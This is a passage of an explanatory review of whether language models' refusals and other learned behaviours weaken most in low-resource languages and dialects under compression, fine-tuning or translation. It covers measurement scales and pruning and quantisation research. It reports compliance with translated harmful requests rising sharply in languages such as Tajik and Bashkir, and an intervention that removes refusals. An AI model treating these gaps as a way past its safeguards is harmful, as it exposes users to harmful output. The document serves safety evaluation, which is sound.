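# Are learned behaviours most fragile in underrepresented languages and dialects?

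## What fragility means and how it is measured across languages

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, which their developers train to answer questions usefully and to decline requests for help with crime. This training instils tendencies that later changes can weaken. A company may compress a finished model to run on cheaper hardware, or train it further on the company's own documents. A user may write to it in a dialect that nobody tested. Each of these is a *perturbation*, a change to a model or its input after this initial training. The *fragility* of a behaviour is how much it worsens under a given perturbation.

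Many people suspect that learned behaviours are most fragile in languages with little training data. For example, a compressed model might still refuse harmful requests in English but stop refusing them in Tajik. Many models already behave worse in Tajik before compression, so finding that a compressed model misbehaves in Tajik is not enough to show that compression caused it.

### Two stages of training, both mostly in English

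In pretraining, the stage that uses by far the most text, a developer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of documents. Grammar, factual knowledge and the ability to translate come mainly from this stage, and the model gets little training in languages that hardly occur in the collection.

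Few developers disclose the mix of languages in their pretraining text, so outsiders have to estimate it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases and found that only two met its criterion for reporting these languages. None of the 14 releases that give outsiders substantial access to training code and data met it. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated the mix by having models from several open families generate 100,000 passages each without a prompt, then counting the languages in the output. By this estimate, English makes up about 92% of the pretraining text of Llama 3.1, 75% of Gemma 3's and 73% of Qwen 3's, compared with 43% of a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Chinese makes up another 23% of Qwen 3's, which leaves less than 4% for all other languages combined. For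 Llama 2, whose developer published the shares, the estimated and published rankings of languages correlated at 0.77 to 0.80, which supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages.

Takase and Honda also offer a reason for the imbalance. Scores on translated mathematics and general-knowledge tests rise with the total amount of training, largely regardless of the language of the training text, so developers who want better scores have little incentive to add text in other languages.

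Refusals come mostly from a later stage, safety training. One widely used method is direct preference optimisation, which Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) applied to twelve European languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. The developer collects harmful requests and pairs each with a refusal, marked as preferred, and a harmful answer, marked as rejected. Training then raises the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer.

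Material for this stage is even more skewed towards English than web text. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that English was studied about ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Of the 24 leading models with published technical reports that they examined, 20 supported many languages, and five of those reported safety training and adversarial testing in them. Part of the reason is that native speakers are slow and expensive to recruit for such unpleasant material, as Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) point out in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Using a language model to translate the harmful prompts often fails too, because well-trained models refuse. Even Apertus,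 an open model built for many languages, was not safety-tested in all the languages it was trained on, according to its technical report, *Apertus* (2025).

English refusal training carries over to other languages, though unevenly. Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests after others had removed that behaviour. After English-only training, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 0.05% of harmful requests in English and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training on all twelve languages, with twelve times as many examples, lowered the Slovenian rate to 1.5%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, however, English-only training worked about as well for Slovenian as training on all twelve languages.

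### Low-resource languages, resource classes and dialects

A *low-resource language* has little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. (In a labelled dataset, people have attached answers to the data, such as translations or judgements of whether a message is abusive.) Researchers usually measure a language's resources by its *resource class*, on a scale from 0 to 5. Joshi, Santy and colleagues introduced the scale in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020) and applied it to nearly 2,500 languages. They classified each language by its number of Wikipedia pages, as a measure of unlabelled text, and its number of entries in two large catalogues of labelled data. The table gives their counts, with descriptions adapted from *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022).

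| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, hardly any labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Afrikaans |
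| 4 | Much unlabelled text, a fair amount of labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | A dominant online presence and heavy investment | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its class. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists 8.4 million native speakers for Tajik and 1.1 million for Bashkir, yet both are in class 1. Yoruba has 47 million and is in class 2, while Belarusian has 5.1 million and is in class 3.

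The classes are rough and becoming outdated. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues that being poorly resourced is a state that can change, not an inherent property of a language. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) proposes revising the scheme by the amount of text in Common Crawl. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), an analysis of 150 papers, found that researchers apply the label on grounds as different as missing data, missing software and a shortage of trained linguists. Languages within a class also vary considerably. Of two class 0 languages the paper compares, Warlpiri in Australia has four times as many speakers as Numma-guhooni in Kenya and some language software of its own, while Numma-guhooni has no sign of digital support. The classes also describe the resources that exist in the world,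 whereas fragility should depend on how much of a language went into a particular model, a figure developers seldom publish.

A *dialect* is a regional or social variety of a language that differs from its standard written form. Resource classes are assigned to whole languages, so a speaker of a class 5 language may still write in a dialect that training data barely contain. If a dialect has no standard spelling, writers spell the same word in several ways, and each spelling appears less often than the word itself. Training data can also favour one standard variety over another. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audits six widely used pretraining collections, including Wikipedia, for a bias towards American English.

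### The baseline gap

The *baseline gap* is the difference in performance between two languages before anybody changes the model. It can be enormous. Ivanova put translated harmful requests to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open Chinese model, and recorded the *compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. It was 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. (The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model declines.)

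Such results show that safety training is weak in low-resource languages, though they are often cited as evidence that it is fragile there. A behaviour must be learned before it can be fragile, and a model may never have learned to refuse in Tajik.

Models sometimes fail more often in English than in smaller languages. When Neuwinger and colleagues translated 200 harmful requests into about 60 languages, the rate of harmful answers from Olmo 3.1 rose from 0% in English to an average of 13.7% in translation. For Llama 3.3 it fell from 13.0% to 5.3%, and for Qwen3.5 it stayed at or below 0.5% in every language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations, each a model at one sampling setting, in ten languages. Twenty-two of them failed most often in English. Sixteen of those 22 were Grok configurations, so the count overstates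 the number of independent cases, but it still shows that English is not always the safest language.

Translation fits these definitions awkwardly because writing to a model in Tajik instead of English is itself a change of input. For that perturbation, the measured effect is the gap between the two languages. For compression and further training, the gap and the effect are different quantities, so a study has to measure each language twice, before and after the change.

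### A difference of differences

To compare fragility, a researcher runs the original and the altered model on the same prompts in both languages and subtracts twice:

(language A after − language A before) − (English after − English before)

A negative result means that language A lost more than English under the same perturbation. Economists use a similar calculation, difference-in-differences, to estimate the effects of policies. They have to guess what would have happened to a region without the policy, whereas a researcher can simply run the unaltered copy of the model. In both fields, though, the answer can depend on the scale of measurement. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, warns that if two groups move in parallel in raw values, they will generally not do so in logarithms.

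In an invented example, compression lowers the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 95% to 92% in English and from 60% to 50% in language A. If every harmful request that the model does not refuse counts as a failure, the failure rate rises from 5% to 8% in English and from 40% to 50% in language A.

| Scale | English | Language A | Who lost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals lost, in percentage points | 3 | 10 | Language A |
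| Refusals lost, as a share of the starting rate | 3% | 17% | Language A |
| Growth in failures | 1.6 times (5% to 8%) | 1.25 times (40% to 50%) | English |
| Loss in log-odds | 0.50 | 0.41 | English, slightly |

The odds of a refusal are the number of refusals for each failure to refuse, and log-odds are their natural logarithm. Near 0% and 100%, the same change in log-odds produces a smaller change in percentage points than it does near 50%. In English the odds fall from 19 to 11.5, and in language A they fall from 1.5 to 1. Language A's refusal rate fell to 50%, but it would have fallen to 47.6% if its log-odds had dropped as much as they did in English.

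*Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* describes the same problem in psychology and says that experimental researchers largely overlook it. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from memory, where influences that are additive in their effect on memory strength are no longer additive when measured as percentages of items recalled. Similarly, if a model has some underlying inclination to refuse, and compression weakens it equally in every language, the refusal rate will still drop most in languages where it was moderate before compression.

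Researchers use all four scales or close variants of them. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) averages plain changes in score for each language. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) divide each change by the language's own starting score, so a drop from 49.8 to 43.3 on a mathematics test counts as 13.1%. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports relative change in compliance, which amounts to the growth in failures. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) gives ratios of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In one compressed model, the ratio was 1.35 for English and 4.37 for Arabic. A ratio suits perplexity because it has no upper limit, but these ratios should not be compared with percentage losses of accuracy.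 Zhang and colleagues use log-odds, though they measure only the gap. Their model adds separate terms for a system's general safety, prompt difficulty and language difficulty, with a remainder for prompts that are unusually hard in one particular language. It predicted safe and unsafe answers well in a language left out of the fitting, scoring 0.875 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which makes log-odds a reasonable scale for refusals, though not the only one.

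The best scale depends on the purpose of the measurement. Percentage points show how many more harmful answers users receive per hundred requests, so they suit questions about harm to users, and by that standard language A is clearly worse off. An engineer who has sized a second safety filter to catch a known number of failures may care more about the relative increase, which is 60% in English. Log-odds best suit questions about mechanism, such as whether compression damages a model's internal machinery more in one language than in another.

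Some findings hold on every scale that keeps scores in the same order. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that some rescaling can always remove an interaction if the plotted lines do not cross, but none can if they do. A comparison between two languages therefore holds on all these scales if one language improves while the other worsens, or if one falls through the whole range that the other falls through. The easiest way to get such a result is to compare languages that start with the same score. If both begin at 90% and one ends at 80% and the other at 85%, the first has lost more on any of these scales. The baselines in the invented example are too far apart for this, so the next best option is to repeat the analysis on several plausible scales, as *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* did with reaction times.

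Chance matters too, because a difference of differences combines the sampling error of four measurements. If each of the four rates came from 500 separate prompts, the 7-point difference in the example would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, putting it at the edge of conventional statistical significance. Using the same prompts before and after usually reduces the error.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

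A score near the end of its range can't move much further in that direction. In Ivanova's test, the model already complied with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, so no perturbation could raise that rate by more than 8 points. Similarly, guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, so a model that starts at 30% in a language can lose only about 5 points before it is guessing. These floor and ceiling effects make the worst-served languages look robust. They can also hide fragility in English, since a model that refuses nearly everything in English may weaken considerably before any answer changes.

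Limits of this kind can also make an interaction appear where none exists. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* surveys experiments on the brief lapse in which people miss a second target soon after a first. In every experiment where the difficulty of the first target seemed to change the size of the lapse, the accuracy curves converged near the 100% limit. When the curves stayed well below that limit, they were roughly parallel and the effect was absent.

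One remedy is to divide the change by the room that was left for it. Ivanova does so for compliance rates, written as fractions:

(compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Correcting for headroom, the gap between starting compliance and 100%, can greatly change a comparison between languages. An intervention designed to switch refusals off raised compliance from 24.7% to 99.8% in Belarusian and from 87.9% to 97.7% in Bashkir, rises of about 75 and 10 percentage points. These rises covered nearly 100% of the headroom in Belarusian and 81% in Bashkir, so the intervention removed most refusals in both languages.

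Headroom normalisation is less neutral than it may appear. If every answer is either a refusal or compliance, the formula gives exactly the relative fall in refusals, which is the second row of the invented example (3% for English, 17% for language A). Using it therefore means choosing one of the four scales. It also magnifies noise where headroom is small. In Ivanova's data, a compliance rate of 92.0% has a 95% confidence interval from 89.9% to 94.1%, which is about half as wide as the remaining headroom. The formula is also asymmetric, with a maximum of 1 but no comparable lower limit. A 16-point fall in Bashkir compliance, for example, comes out as −1.30.

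The identity with relative loss no longer holds when a study separately counts *invalid answers*, which are unrelated or unintelligible and so neither refuse nor help. In language A, a damaged model's refusal rate may fall by 10 points while its rate of gibberish rises by 10, leaving compliance unchanged. The model would then be less safe by its refusal rate but not by its compliance rate. An automatic judge usually decides which answers are invalid, and it may itself be less reliable in language A than in English.

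## Why the same change to a model can hurt rare inputs more

The idea that compression and further training do most damage where data are scarce comes largely from research on image classifiers, programs that assign labels to photographs. *Pruning* compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero, *quantisation* compresses it by storing its numbers with fewer bits, and *fine-tuning* trains it further on a smaller dataset. The argument starts from the observation that all three procedures raise or lower each weight slightly, or leave it unchanged. The result of any of them can therefore be written as a list of changes, d, with one entry per weight.

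### Slope and curvature

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for a language model measures how poorly it predicts the next word. Let g be a group of inputs, such as all text in one language. If d is small, the loss on that group changes by approximately

(gradient of g)·d + ½ d′Hd

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the group's loss rises as that weight increases. The dot means multiplying each slope by the change in its weight and adding up the results. This slope term is positive if the change moves the weights in a direction where the group's loss initially rises, and negative if the loss initially falls.

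H is the curvature of the group's loss, a table of how each slope changes as each weight moves. The expression d′Hd is one number, the curvature along the direction of the change multiplied by the square of the change's length. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the curvature term but only doubles the slope term. Higher curvature is like a narrower valley, where the same sideways step from the bottom leads further up.

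If the loss has a slope of 2 and a curvature of 10 with respect to a single weight, raising the weight by 0.1 adds 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 to the loss. Lowering it by 0.1 changes the loss by −0.20 + 0.05 = −0.15, so the model gets better.

*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this expansion to derive an upper limit on the damage from pruning. Leaving aside smaller terms, a group's loss rises by at most the length of its gradient times the length of d, plus half its largest curvature times the square of d's length. This is a worst case, because a steep slope can add a lot to a group's loss only if the change points uphill. *FairCompressAgent* (2026), a system that compresses models for programmable chips, applies the same expansion to any change of weights and favours changes with a small estimated increase in loss for the worse-served group.

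### Why a rare group can have a steeper slope

Suppose that a share p of the training data belongs to a rare group and the rest to a common one. Training lowers the average loss, in which each group counts in proportion to its share, and comes to rest where the average slope is zero:

p·g_rare + (1 − p)·g_common = 0

Here g_rare and g_common are the gradients of the two groups. Rearranging gives

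g_rare = −((1 − p)/p)·g_common

If p is 1%, the rare group's gradient is 99 times as long as the common group's and points the opposite way. For every rare example, 99 common ones pull the weights in the other direction, so the two groups balance only if the rare example pulls 99 times as hard as each common one. If p is 10%, the rare group's gradient is 9 times as long.

A developer who watches only the average loss will not see the consequences. If p is 1%, a change that adds 0.99 to the rare group's loss through the slope term takes 0.01 off the common group's loss, and the two effects cancel exactly when weighted by the groups' shares.

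Tran and colleagues prove this result and test it on UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 photographs of faces. In a network trained to classify ethnicity, smaller groups had larger gradients. They also copied the photographs of one sex up to 20 times in the training data. The gradient for men was initially larger than the gradient for women, but became smaller once the men's photographs had been copied enough times. This is stronger evidence that group size affects the gradient than the comparison between ethnic groups, which may also differ in how hard they are to classify.

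The proof works only for two groups. With three or more, the weighted gradients still sum to zero, but two large groups can balance each other and leave a small one with hardly any slope. A low-resource language closely related to a common one may pull the weights in much the same direction, in which case there is no reason to expect its slope to be steep.

### When slope does not decide

The factor of 99 is the ratio of the two gradients and doesn't give the size of either. If the model fits both groups fully, both gradients are zero, and only curvature can make a change hurt one group more than the other. The derivation also assumes that training continued until the average gradient was zero. It applies to the training data, and the gradient may differ on new text in the same language.

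Quantisation moves each weight to a nearby value. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the slopes, the slope term averages to zero over many possible roundings, leaving the curvature term. But any single quantised model has one particular set of errors, and its slope term varies in proportion to the length of the gradient. On these assumptions, a rare group with a steep slope should get less predictable results from quantisation, better or worse, but the slope should not make its results worse on average.

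Pruning is less random, since it always sets weights to zero. Fine-tuning is not random, because it changes weights to reduce the loss on the new data. Whether fine-tuning on a set of English documents increases the loss on Tajik depends on the directions of the two gradients relative to each other.

The slope term can be negative, so compression can improve a model's results for some groups. When there are only two groups, a slope term that hurts one must help the other. Gains in some languages after compression therefore do not refute the theory, but allowing for them also makes the theory harder to test.

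Curvature is also linked to performance. For a classifier that assigns probability f to "yes", Tran and colleagues show that two things limit a group's largest curvature: how wrong the classifier is about the group, and f(1 − f). The second is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided at 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Groups that the model classifies correctly and confidently therefore have low curvature, while groups near the border between two answers can have high curvature.

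All of this holds for small changes, but much of the classic evidence comes from heavy pruning, which sets about 95% of the weights to zero.

### Margins and yes-or-no behaviour

Loss changes smoothly, but refusing a request is a yes-or-no decision. We can model this decision with a margin, the amount by which the score for refusing exceeds the score for complying. Suppose a perturbation adds random noise to the margin, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s. A refusal flips to compliance if the noise is negative and larger in size than the margin. This happens with probability Φ(−margin/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

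| Margin before the change | Chance that the decision flips |
|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 50% |
| 0.5s | 31% |
| 1s | 16% |
| 2s | 2% |
| 3s | 0.1% |

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests with a typical margin of 2s in English and 0.5s in Tajik, where s is the standard deviation of the noise that a change such as compression adds to its scores. The same noise then undoes about 2% of its English refusals and 31% of its Tajik ones. This can happen even if compression disturbs the model's workings no more in Tajik than in English. The same reasoning applies to changes in the input, because a misspelt or translated request also shifts the scores.

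Noise can also turn compliance into refusal. If a model refuses only 10 of 100 harmful requests in some language, and every decision has a margin of 0.5s, noise turns about 3 of the 10 refusals into compliance and about 28 of the 90 cases of compliance into refusals. The number of refusals rises from 10 to about 35. Pure noise would therefore tend to improve a behaviour that already fails most of the time. On this account, the net loss should be greatest where a model refuses most requests but only narrowly. A large loss in a language where the model seldom refused would point to a systematic push towards compliance. The account also leaves out invalid answers, because it uses a single margin between refusing and complying.

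*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the idea to research on compressed language models. It counted "flips", answers that change after compression. On multiple-choice questions, answers changed most when the model had given its top two options similar probabilities. The gap between those probabilities was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, and wrong answers changed more often. As a result, newly right answers roughly offset newly wrong ones, and accuracy hardly changed.

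Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested the formula in *The Vulnerability Window*. They quantised eight reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it or choose the best of several answers, and compared the models' decisions before and after on 2,985 pairs of answers. One model's accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points even though 119 of its decisions changed, because 60 became wrong and 59 became right. Across 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, 89% to 100% of the changed decisions had an original margin below 2s. Among decisions with margins that small, those that were originally wrong changed 1.5 to 3 times as often as those that were right. Under one method, the share of all decisions with such margins fell from 25% in the smallest model of a family to 7% in the largest, which would explain why small models are more fragile.

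The formula is better at ranking decisions by risk than at counting flips. It predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations, typically by 20% to 45%. When Shewale and colleagues used ordinary chatbots to judge between two answers, it sometimes predicted too few. One such judge changed 37.6% of its decisions against a prediction of 23.6%, partly because decisions with margins of 3s to 5s also flipped. A chatbot deciding whether to refuse probably resembles these judges more than it resembles a reward model, so a wide margin may protect refusals less than the table suggests. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports a much closer fit for language models that fill in many words at once. With s fitted to the data, the curve differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 points in one model and 0.8 in another, and near-ties flipped about half the time.

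*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) provides the best evidence for treating different kinds of compression alike. Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 models using nine methods, including quantisation, pruning, removing whole layers and adding random noise to the weights. For each copy, Felicio compared how much probability moved between possible next words with how often the most likely word changed. The ratio was close to one whatever the method, with a median of 1.05, and the methods reduced margins about as often as they increased them.

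However, similar numbers of flips can have very different effects on accuracy. In one model, two pruning methods changed nearly the same share of word choices on a set of mathematics problems, but accuracy fell by 33.3 points with one and rose by 4.8 with the other. Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns against assuming that it behaves the same way. The texts were in English, computer code and machine-translated Portuguese, so the result may not extend to low-resource languages.

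*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested changes to the input by giving three sizes of Qwen3 altered versions of French questions. Of the answers that went from right to wrong, between 83% and 96% came from the quarter of originally right answers with the smallest margins.

### What pruned image classifiers forget

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to look beyond the overall accuracy of compressed networks. Because networks with the same design differ by chance, it compared groups of 30 networks trained at each setting. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%. In 637 classes, the change in accuracy differed significantly from that average fall. Some classes gained, but the average loss was much larger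 than the average gain.

Storing the weights in 8 bits instead shifted 119 or 144 classes, depending on the method, and storing them in 16 bits shifted 58. At the significance threshold used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would count as shifted by chance, so the 16-bit result is close to what chance would produce, while heavy pruning shifted far more classes than chance would.

They then picked out the images for which the pruned networks' most common label differed from the unpruned networks'. At the heaviest pruning, these made up about 10% of the test set. Unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly. Eighty-five people inspected a sample of these and other images without knowing which were which. They judged that 44% of the picked-out images required a fine distinction, such as that between a crib-like bassinet and a cradle, compared with 9% of the others. They found a wrong or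 inadequate label on 20%, compared with 9% of the others. These are close calls, as the margin account would predict, and many are rare only in the sense of being odd. The ImageNet results are therefore better evidence that pruning hurts hard examples than that it hurts underrepresented groups.

In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether a person is blond, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the false positive rate, the share of non-blond people labelled blond, rose by about 50% for men and 6% for women, relative to the unpruned networks. The pruned rates in the table are calculated from the relative increases reported in the paper.

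| Error | Men, unpruned | Men, 95% pruned | Women, unpruned | Women, 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond person labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond person labelled non-blond | 63% | 68% | 19% | 27% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Hooker and colleagues link the increase of a half to the scarcity of blond men, but it is a rise of less than half a percentage point from a very low rate, and it concerns men who are not blond, who are common in the data. The second row shows the rare group, blond men. The original networks already missed 63% of them, so there were fewer correct answers to lose. Pruning lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points for blond men and nearly 8 for blond women. Relative to the original accuracy, the drop was larger for blond men, about 14% against 10%. Which group pruning hurt more therefore depends on the scale, as it can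 with refusals. Images with rare attributes were also overrepresented among those whose labels changed after pruning, which supports the scarcity explanation more clearly.

Tran and colleagues found the pattern their theory predicts when they pruned models trained on the UTKFace photographs. Accuracy for White people, who made up 42% of the data, held at every level of pruning and rose at high levels. Accuracy for people in the category "Others", who made up 7%, dropped drastically. That group also had lower accuracy, a larger gradient and higher curvature before pruning, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the drop. Pruning did not always widen the gaps between groups. When they trained a smaller network and grouped the photographs by age, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst age groups shrank from 17.9 percentage points at 30% pruning to 13.4 at 90%.

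*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reviews later work and concludes that results vary with the method, the task and the group, and that moderate pruning need not increase bias. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studies small networks that detect intrusions into connected devices, and traces most of the uneven damage to a procedure that prunes layer by layer. Changing the procedure removes that damage, but some remains that seems to come from pruning itself.

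### Memorising rare examples

The same prediction follows from a different argument that doesn't involve slopes or margins. Feldman (2019) notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that data contain many rare types, such as an unusual species photographed from an unusual angle. When a type appears only once in the training data and nothing else reveals its label, a model can get it right only by memorising that example. Compression leaves less room for memorising, so it should reduce accuracy most in groups where many types appear once.

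In Feldman's worked example, two groups each contain 5,000 types, a few common and most rare. The larger group has 50,000 training examples and the smaller one has 10,000. Halving the model's ability to memorise raises the error rate by about 1.5 points in the larger group and 3.5 points in the smaller one. Having more types has a similar effect to having fewer examples. When 50,000 examples are spread over 25,000 types, the same halving raises the error rate by 3.1 points. The example assumes that knowing one type never helps with another. Languages share vocabulary and grammar, so the example probably overstates how much accuracy a low-resource language would lose.

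Some evidence suggests that rare knowledge occupies parts of a network that few other inputs use. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) switched off one to three neurons with large gradients in an image classifier. Accuracy changed markedly on minority groups in the training data but hardly at all on the majority.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model with 7 billion weights (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025). If changing the weights in some direction strongly affects the model's output on a few inputs and has no effect on the rest, that direction has low curvature on average, so it looks unimportant. They removed such directions from three layers and tested the model's recall of facts. Recall of company chief executives, among the rarest kinds of fact in the test, fell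 by 78%, while recall of countries' largest cities changed by only a few points. Their ranking of facts by frequency was approximate, and they designed the procedure to remove memorised text. Even so, a compression method that ranks weights by their average importance could have the same effect by accident.

Research on training length, however, suggests that more training can make a model more fragile. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small models on between 4 and 128 billion words and word pieces, then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The longer a model had trained, the more its predictions deteriorated. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) gave the same pattern. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) had reported the equivalent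 for quantisation.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes the explanation for quantisation. It found that the damage from quantisation rises abruptly when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and that this accounts for most of the apparent effect of data. Springer and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss because they lowered the rate to zero for every small model, which removes the most obvious form of that problem.

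By analogy, a given change to a model might harm a language it has barely learned less than it harms English. The analogy is loose because these studies compare whole models trained for different lengths of time, whereas a low-resource language shares a single model's weights with languages the model has learned far better.

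## Compression and output quality

Speakers of low-resource languages often need compressed models most, and the theory of rare groups predicts that compression will also hurt them most. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) named this problem in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*. They compared 22 languages and found that speakers of those with less data tend to live in countries where a gigabyte of mobile data costs a larger share of monthly income. These speakers also have the least access to powerful hardware.

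### Early results from pruning

Ahia and colleagues trained separate small models to translate English into Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and German. They pruned the models during training by removing the weights closest to zero. With 50% to 80% of the weights removed, the models kept at least 95% of their BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation. Scores dropped sharply once 90% or more of the weights were removed, and they dropped further on randomly sampled sentences than on a test set of common ones.

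In one version of the experiment, every language had 200,000 training sentences. Pruning then hurt translation of common sentences at about the same rate in all four languages. Even 90% pruning barely changed human ratings of these translations. On a six-point scale, German fell from 4.17 to 4.06, Yoruba stayed at 3.66, and Igbo and Hausa rose by less than 0.1. We would expect this if the amount of data matters more than the language itself, though four languages are too few to settle it.

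With so little training data, pruning also helped on unfamiliar material. The models were trained on Jehovah's Witnesses magazines, and those with 90% of their weights removed did better than unpruned ones on text from other sources, such as software documentation. The German results suggest that the unpruned model had memorised unusual sentences without getting better at similar new ones. On unusual sentences from the training data, the unpruned model scored 62 and the pruned model 25, but on new sentences of the same kind they scored 22 and 23. Feldman's argument about memorising rare examples doesn't apply here, because it depends on those examples helping with later inputs.

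In *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*, Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mBERT, a model with 177 million weights trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, to find the names of people, places and organisations in 40 of them. They pruned the model during fine-tuning. Removing 50% to 70% of the weights improved results in 26 languages, including Javanese, Burmese and Yoruba, which had only 100 training sentences each. Heavier pruning reversed the pattern, and the languages with the least fine-tuning data lost most, both in points and as a share of their starting score. Those languages also made up little of mBERT's original training text and tended to start with lower scores. Ogueji and colleagues say they cannot identify the exact cause.

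In both studies, training continued while weights were being removed, so the remaining weights could adapt. Developers usually quantise a language model after training, so the model has no such chance to recover.

### How quantisation works

A language model typically stores each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantisation replaces these with small whole numbers and a shared scale. In the simplest method, we find the largest weight in a matrix W, ignoring signs, and calculate the scale for N bits:

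Δ = max|W| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

The denominator is the largest whole number the format allows, which is 127 at 8 bits and 7 at 4 bits. We then divide every weight by Δ, round to the nearest whole number and store the result. When the model runs, it multiplies each stored number by Δ to approximate the original weight.

Suppose a matrix contains the five weights below. The largest is 0.70, so the scale is about 0.0055 at 8 bits and 0.10 at 4 bits.

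| Original weight | Stored at 8 bits | Restored | Stored at 4 bits | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 127 | 0.700 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.31 | −56 | −0.309 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.12 | 22 | 0.121 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 7 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.02 | −4 | −0.022 | 0 | 0 |

The error in a weight is at most half the scale. At 4 bits the two smallest weights become zero, just as they would under pruning.

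A single large weight can make the others much less precise. If the matrix also contained a weight of 7.0, the 4-bit scale would rise to 1.0 and the five weights in the table would be rounded to 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Engineers therefore often use a separate scale for each column of the matrix, or for each group of weights within a column, commonly 128 per group. Smaller groups give more accurate weights but need more scales. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

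The NF4 format, which the BitsAndBytes software library uses, spaces its 16 permitted values unevenly to suit weights that follow a bell curve. Some methods also quantise activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the model runs.

### Calibration data

Rounding each weight to the nearest value keeps the error in that weight small, but users only notice errors in the output, which depend on the text the model is processing. More advanced methods therefore run sample text through the model first. GPTQ rounds a matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns to offset the error on the sample text. AWQ finds which inputs to each layer tend to be largest on the sample text, and scales up the weights that multiply them before rounding, so that those weights lose less precision. The sample text, called *calibration data*, is usually English, so neither method would correct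 for an error that only affects Hausa.

Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) varied the language of the calibration data in *Calibrating Beyond English* but kept the amount the same. The table shows how much 4-bit quantisation raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text, calculated from the perplexities they report.

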